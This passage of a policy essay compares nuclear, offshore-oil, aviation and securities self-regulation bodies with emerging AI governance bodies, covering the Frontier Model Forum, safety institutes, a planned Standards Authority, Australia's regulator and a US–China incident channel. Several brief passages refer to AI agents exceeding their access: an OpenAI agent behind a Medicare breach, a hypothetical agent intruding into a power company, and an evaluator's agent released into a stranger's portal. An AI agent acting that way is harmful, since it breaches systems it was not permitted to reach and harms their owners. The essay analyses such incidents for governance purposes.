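It is unclear how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every operator joined and there is no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators began training on better simulators. Changes of ownership may explain part of the later progress. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that reactors sold to independent power companies became no less safe, and by some measures safer.

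Both INPO's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors also missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold the pressure. INPO probably deserves the most credit for sending each plant's lessons to all the others and checking that they acted on them, because nobody else did that work.

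### When a rival's accident is your problem

Rees's argument can be put into a simple model. Let n be the number of companies and H what each of them loses when another has an accident, for example through new rules. If joint reviews reduce the yearly chance of an accident at each company by Δ, every member gains

(n − 1)ΔH

a year from the greater safety of the others. With invented figures of 50 companies, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points and a loss of $100 million, that is 49 × 0.001 × $100 million, or $4.9 million a year. With six AI developers and the same figures it is only $500,000. A small industry therefore has less reason to pay for mutual inspection, unless the shared loss is much larger.

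H could even be negative. Electricity companies in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so an accident in Pennsylvania brought no new customers to a company in Texas. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one might gain more business from a rival's accident than it loses through public anger. The Medicare breach suggests that H is positive at least sometimes. OpenAI's agent caused it, but the rules Australia now proposes would bind every frontier developer operating there.

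### Equipment held in common

Whereas INPO works to prevent accidents, the Marine Well Containment Company owns equipment for responding to leaks from underwater oil wells. This includes capping stacks, which are heavy assemblies of valves that fit on top of a damaged well, and equipment for bringing escaping oil to ships. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced the company in July 2010, days after engineers had stopped the flow from the Deepwater Horizon well, and committed $1 billion. BP and several others joined later. An initial system was ready in February 2011, and a larger one, designed to handle up to 100,000 barrels a day, followed about four years later.

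The government gave oil companies a strong reason to pay for this. From November 2010, an operator that wanted to drill in deep water had to show that it had access to containment equipment. Companies outside the group can buy access for a single well. The rule did not give one group a monopoly on supplying the equipment, and smaller operators formed a rival consortium, HWCG, which relies partly on vessels that do other work in the Gulf of Mexico until an emergency.

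In July 2012 regulators had the company lower a capping stack through about 6,900 feet of water, attach it to a mock wellhead and test it under pressure. This was a real advance over BP's spill plan, which had relied on what its equipment could do in theory. But the company has apparently never had to cap a real blowout, and a mock wellhead does not release oil and gas. The company also can't take credit for a lack of blowouts, because its equipment does nothing to prevent them.

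Sharing works in this industry because two wells rarely fail at the same time. If ten members each had an independent 1% chance of a blowout in a year, the chance of two or more in the same year would be about 0.4%. An AI version of the company could keep engineers on call who know how to preserve a suspended machine's memory, and a vetted model ready for analysing attack logs. Hugging Face had to find such a model during an attack. But AI incidents may not be independent. If a flaw in one popular agent affected 300 deployers on the same night, they would all need those engineers at once, so the members would have to agree beforehand on who gets help first.

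### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) comes closest to organising prevention without waiting for a new disaster. American airlines, aircraft manufacturers, unions and government agencies take part. But CAST too was created in response to accidents. In 1996, the crashes of a ValuJet and a TWA airliner killed 340 people, and a presidential commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. Government and industry formed CAST in 1997 to pursue that goal.

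CAST's method depends on them much less. Specialists first work out which kinds of accident account for most of the risk and propose remedies. They then estimate how much risk each remedy would remove, roughly by multiplying the share of the risk it addresses by its effectiveness and by the share of the fleet that will adopt it. Suppose flying into terrain accounts for 25% of the risk, a warning device would prevent 80% of such crashes, and 90% of aircraft carry it. The device removes 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 18%, of the total risk. CAST chooses the remedies with the most benefit for their cost, and its members carry them out and check the results.

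At first the specialists relied mainly on past crashes. Since 2007 they have also had access to flight-recorder data and staff reports from ordinary flights, which airlines pool through a shared programme. If crews keep getting terrain warnings on the approach to one airport, the authorities can redraw the route before a plane crashes.

According to the FAA, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits CAST, along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. CAST's contribution is hard to separate from the others. For example, CAST promoted better terrain-warning devices, but the FAA also made them compulsory. In the almost sixteen years after a crash near Buffalo in February 2009, accidents on scheduled American airlines killed only two passengers.

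In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near Reagan National Airport more than 15,000 times in a little over three years before the collision. The FAA had the data but had not acted on it. Pooling reports of near misses does not help if nobody has the job of looking for a particular pattern and the authority to close a route.

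CAST is therefore good evidence that an industry can keep improving through long periods without a disaster once it has a body for that purpose, but weaker evidence that an industry will create such a body during such a period.

| | INPO | Marine Well Containment Company | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding event | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Two airline crashes, 1996 |
| Members | All US operators of commercial reactors | About ten oil companies | Airlines, manufacturers, unions and agencies |
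| Funding | Members' dues | Members' capital and fees | Members lend staff and pay for their own remedies |
| Powers | Grades plants; the insurer and regulator add consequences | None over how members drill | None, but the FAA can make a remedy compulsory |
| Secrecy | Reviews and grades confidential | Equipment publicly described | Flight data confidential, remedies public |
| Results | Far fewer shutdowns, but no comparison group | Successful drill, no known use in a blowout | Large fall in deaths, with several causes |

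### AI bodies already at work

Three of the AI bodies formed without a disaster to prompt them. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and the British and American governments each announced an institute to test models that November.

The Forum runs the sharing agreement among its members and publishes guidance. It cannot inspect or penalise members, and it does not grade them. It most resembles INPO in its first years, though no regulator backs it.

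The UK's AI Security Institute has technical staff and the trust of several developers. In September 2026 its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Holding both posts, she could pass a warning from the testers to ministers within minutes, whereas Australia's institute heard about the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email. But she needs a deputy, because the arrangement depends on one person.

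CAISI, the American institute, has had less continuity. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and left it without a permanent head, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). CAISI's testers can keep working without a director, but it is harder for them to negotiate access with a large developer or promise that an agreement will survive the next appointment.

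Neither institute can compel a developer to submit a model, so they can lose access to the one whose model most needs testing.

The White House accord of 29 September has no staff of its own, so it is more a set of promises about internal controls and outside audits than a standing body. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes its flexible design and suggests that the FTC could punish a company that breaks its public promise. But Cato points out that nobody has defined "robust" controls, and that the accord does not specify the sanctions or the limits of the government's powers. The companies also choose their own auditors, so they can look for a lenient one more easily than INPO's members, who do not choose their reviewers.

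Responsibility in the US government lies with the new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority of its own. Its leaders are Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Ferguson heads the FTC, so at least one of the four has legal powers through his other job. The Force may help agencies talk to each other, but a future president could dissolve it without congressional approval.

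### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Constantin's report appeared on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers, so the idea did not begin as a response to the attack.

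On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, The Straits Times reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies intended to start without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that they had first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration.

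*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a report in Chinese, gives the fullest account of the authority's planned functions. According to the report, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. If it accredited auditors well, it would remedy a weakness of the White House accord, because companies would have to choose from auditors it had checked.

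In September the working group had also not settled whether the authority would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources. Possible leaders included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and two former White House advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Both have relevant expertise, but METR works inside two of the three founding companies, and the foundation Christiano helps govern has an interest in one of them. The field is so small that the authority will need strict rules on when its advisers must step aside.

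A news aggregator has since described the authority as launched, but the companies have not confirmed this. As of December 2026, it is safer to treat it as a plan.

### Australia's regulator and the channel between Washington and Beijing

Australia's planned regulator would have the strongest powers of any body discussed here. It would enforce six duties on frontier developers: security controls, management of serious risks, independent evaluation, rapid notification of incidents, published safety frameworks, and compliance with standards as they change. The Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. Piper Alderman, a law firm, notes that the government's announcement of 10 November contained no draft law, no start date and no thresholds for deciding which companies are covered. The announcement also did not define "rapid" notification. A parliamentary committee's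 full report was due at the end of November.

The announcement left out the committee's proposal to limit how the government could use a company's voluntary disclosure against that company. The government has separately agreed to explore such protection. If the final law has heavy penalties and no protection, it will repeat the problem that American aviation solved by having NASA receive pilots' reports.

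The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House says both leaders adopted the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but China's foreign ministry wrote of AI. The more serious uncertainty is what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would qualify, and who would be at each end of the channel.

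Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. In mid-November, public statements still left unclear who would staff the warning channel and what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen a few days later, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent also said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*), but that principle about the use of AI does not assign anyone to answer alerts.

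If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would need a channel to tell Beijing quickly that the intrusion was an accident, and Beijing would need some reason to believe it. A caller who already knows the other side's duty officer has a better chance of being believed. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore emphasizes a habit of talking. The line between Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis had permanent operators who exchanged test messages every hour.

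Experience with China is less encouraging. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and contacts remained limited after the United States and China agreed to restore it in 2023 (UA.News, *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*). If either side closes a channel in protest, it is unavailable when relations are worst. The two governments could reduce that risk by leaving routine warnings about AI incidents to technical staff, whose calls carry less political meaning than a general's.

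| Body | Who takes part | Can it compel anyone? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI companies | No | Operating |
| CAISI | US government testers | No | Operating; director resigned in July |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government testers | No | Operating |
| White House accord | Leading US companies | Perhaps, through the FTC | Signed; first deadlines at the end of the month |
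| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Not decided publicly | Planned; reported launch unconfirmed |
| Australia's regulator | All frontier developers operating there | Yes, if parliament passes the law | Announced in November |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | No | Agreed; no public sign of a staffed line |

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to add a worldwide agreement, which G20 leaders would adopt in Manchester in November 2027, at the end of Britain's presidency of the group, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

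### What makes FINRA work

FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for brokers, inspects them and punishes those who break the rules. It was formed by a merger in 2007, but its main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), grew out of a 1938 law passed after the 1929 crash and the scandals that followed. Its members fund it through fees. It can fine firms, and in a typical year it suspends or bars several hundred people from the industry.

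FINRA can do this because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. A barred broker therefore cannot simply move to a firm that is not a member. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules, usually after public comment, and hears appeals against FINRA's penalties.

As reported, the planned AI authority would be privately owned and write standards, like FINRA, but membership would be voluntary and no equivalent of the SEC would oversee it. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave. The companies may hope that customers and insurers will require membership, as the nuclear insurer does, but nobody has announced such a requirement.

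FINRA's history also supports the worry about cartels. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many popular shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at customers' expense. The NASD, FINRA's predecessor, was supposed to supervise those dealers. In 1996 the SEC found that the dealers had too much influence over the NASD, censured it for failing to supervise them, and made it separate regulation from running the market. Christie and Schultz worked outside the industry and found the pattern in published prices, so outsiders will not be able to make a similar discovery about an AI authority if it keeps its test results secret.

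FINRA has missed serious frauds even with the SEC behind it. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that its staff had received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford but had not investigated properly, partly because they doubted that his certificates of deposit fell within their jurisdiction. Disputes about jurisdiction would be common in AI too. For example, an authority for frontier models might decline to investigate an invoice agent that runs on an older model.

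Giving a private body strong powers also raises legal problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation probably may not use that power without government supervision. A private AI authority that Congress empowered to block releases would face the same objection. A voluntary body would avoid it, but could block releases only by companies that had agreed to give it that power.

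### Should the industry run its own body?

The best argument for an industry-run body is that the companies know the most. INPO's reviewers notice bad habits in a control room because many of them have worked in one. A developer's engineers would know which logs to ask for and which explanations to doubt. Private bodies can also pay salaries that attract such people, and they can revise a technical standard in weeks. *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports Hassabis's argument that certification must adapt quickly to the technology and be proportionate to the risk.

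Speed is a weaker argument for an industry body than it looks. A company can write a standard quickly on its own, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still need to agree with each other, and INPO took years to become effective. An industry body could also be faster than the US government was in 2026 without being fast in general. When the executive order stalled, the White House reportedly told the three companies to reach a consensus among themselves first.

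The most common objection is weak enforcement. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Dublin conference where Hassabis spoke that law and regulation were needed and that the industry should get over its "allergy" to them. Stan's account of the authority cites Bill Gates's view that self-regulation is not enough for AI. The nuclear record supports Smith and Gates, since INPO could not fix Peach Bottom by itself. But it also suggests that a regulator alone would do worse, because the NRC had no comparable programme for spreading good practice between plants.

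The cost of the authority's tests could also put smaller rivals at a disadvantage. If the tests cost each developer $5 million a year, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. Fees that rise with revenue would help. FINRA charges its larger firms more and reserves board seats for small ones, and the AI authority could do both from the start.

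A rule that every member must be able to withdraw a dangerous model within an hour would also exclude all open-weight developers, because they cannot recall published weights. The rule might be justified for models that could help make a biological weapon, but if applied to every model, it would mainly protect companies that sell access. 李 reports that the authority does not expect to assess Meta and many open-model developers in its first round, but might once their models reach its thresholds. They would then be subject to thresholds that their competitors had written without them. The Cato Institute makes the same complaint about how the White House accord treats smaller companies.

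FINRA's procedure suggests a reasonable compromise in which the industry drafts the technical rules and a public agency approves them after hearing from smaller developers, deployers and people like the freight company's manager. The agency would need enough expertise to reject a bad rule, which is another reason to worry that CAISI has no permanent head. If no agency is ready, the companies could at least publish draft rules and answer objections in public.

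### Work that no AI body does

The woman at the evaluator could have got little help from any of these bodies on Friday night. None has announced a 24-hour emergency desk that can connect an evaluator, a developer, a cloud provider and a victim. This would be the cheapest gap to close. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes a little over four full-time employees, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. If each costs $200,000 a year, six companies could run the desk for less than $170,000 each. Its staff could also call every number on the contact list once a quarter.

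No AI body owns shared emergency equipment either, such as the vetted model for analysing logs. The Frontier Model Forum would be a natural owner if victims and evaluators could use the equipment without joining the Forum. Regulators could encourage this, as they did in the Gulf of Mexico, by requiring developers to show that they have access to such help and letting them choose the supplier.

Checking that lessons have been acted on is harder, because somebody must be able to look inside the companies. When the evaluator finds it has the wrong address on file, a warning may go out, but no AI body goes back six months later to see whether other evaluators have checked their files. INPO does this for reactors. An AI body that did the same could also run the exercises and retest the weaknesses they reveal. Embedded evaluators such as METR could do part of the checking, but each works under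 its own contract with its own limits.

AI developers also lack comparable grades. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies on safety, but it relies largely on public information and what the companies choose to tell it. Reviewers with inside access could grade each developer confidentially and share the results with the other chief executives and with insurers. The Standards Authority could do this if its founders accepted that one of them would rank last. They would also have to decide who tells a regulator when a grade is alarming. INPO's grades stay private, but the NRC has its own inspectors at every nuclear plant, while no AI developer has government inspectors with full access.

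Finally, a private body cannot inspect a company that refuses to join, and may not know the company exists. An evaluator with two employees and rented cloud machines can release an agent into a stranger's portal as easily as a member can. To cover such firms, the body needs either a law, like the one that requires brokers to join FINRA, or cooperation from the few companies that sell these firms models and computing power. For example, a developer could accept only evaluators registered with the emergency desk, much as the nuclear insurer accepts only members of INPO.
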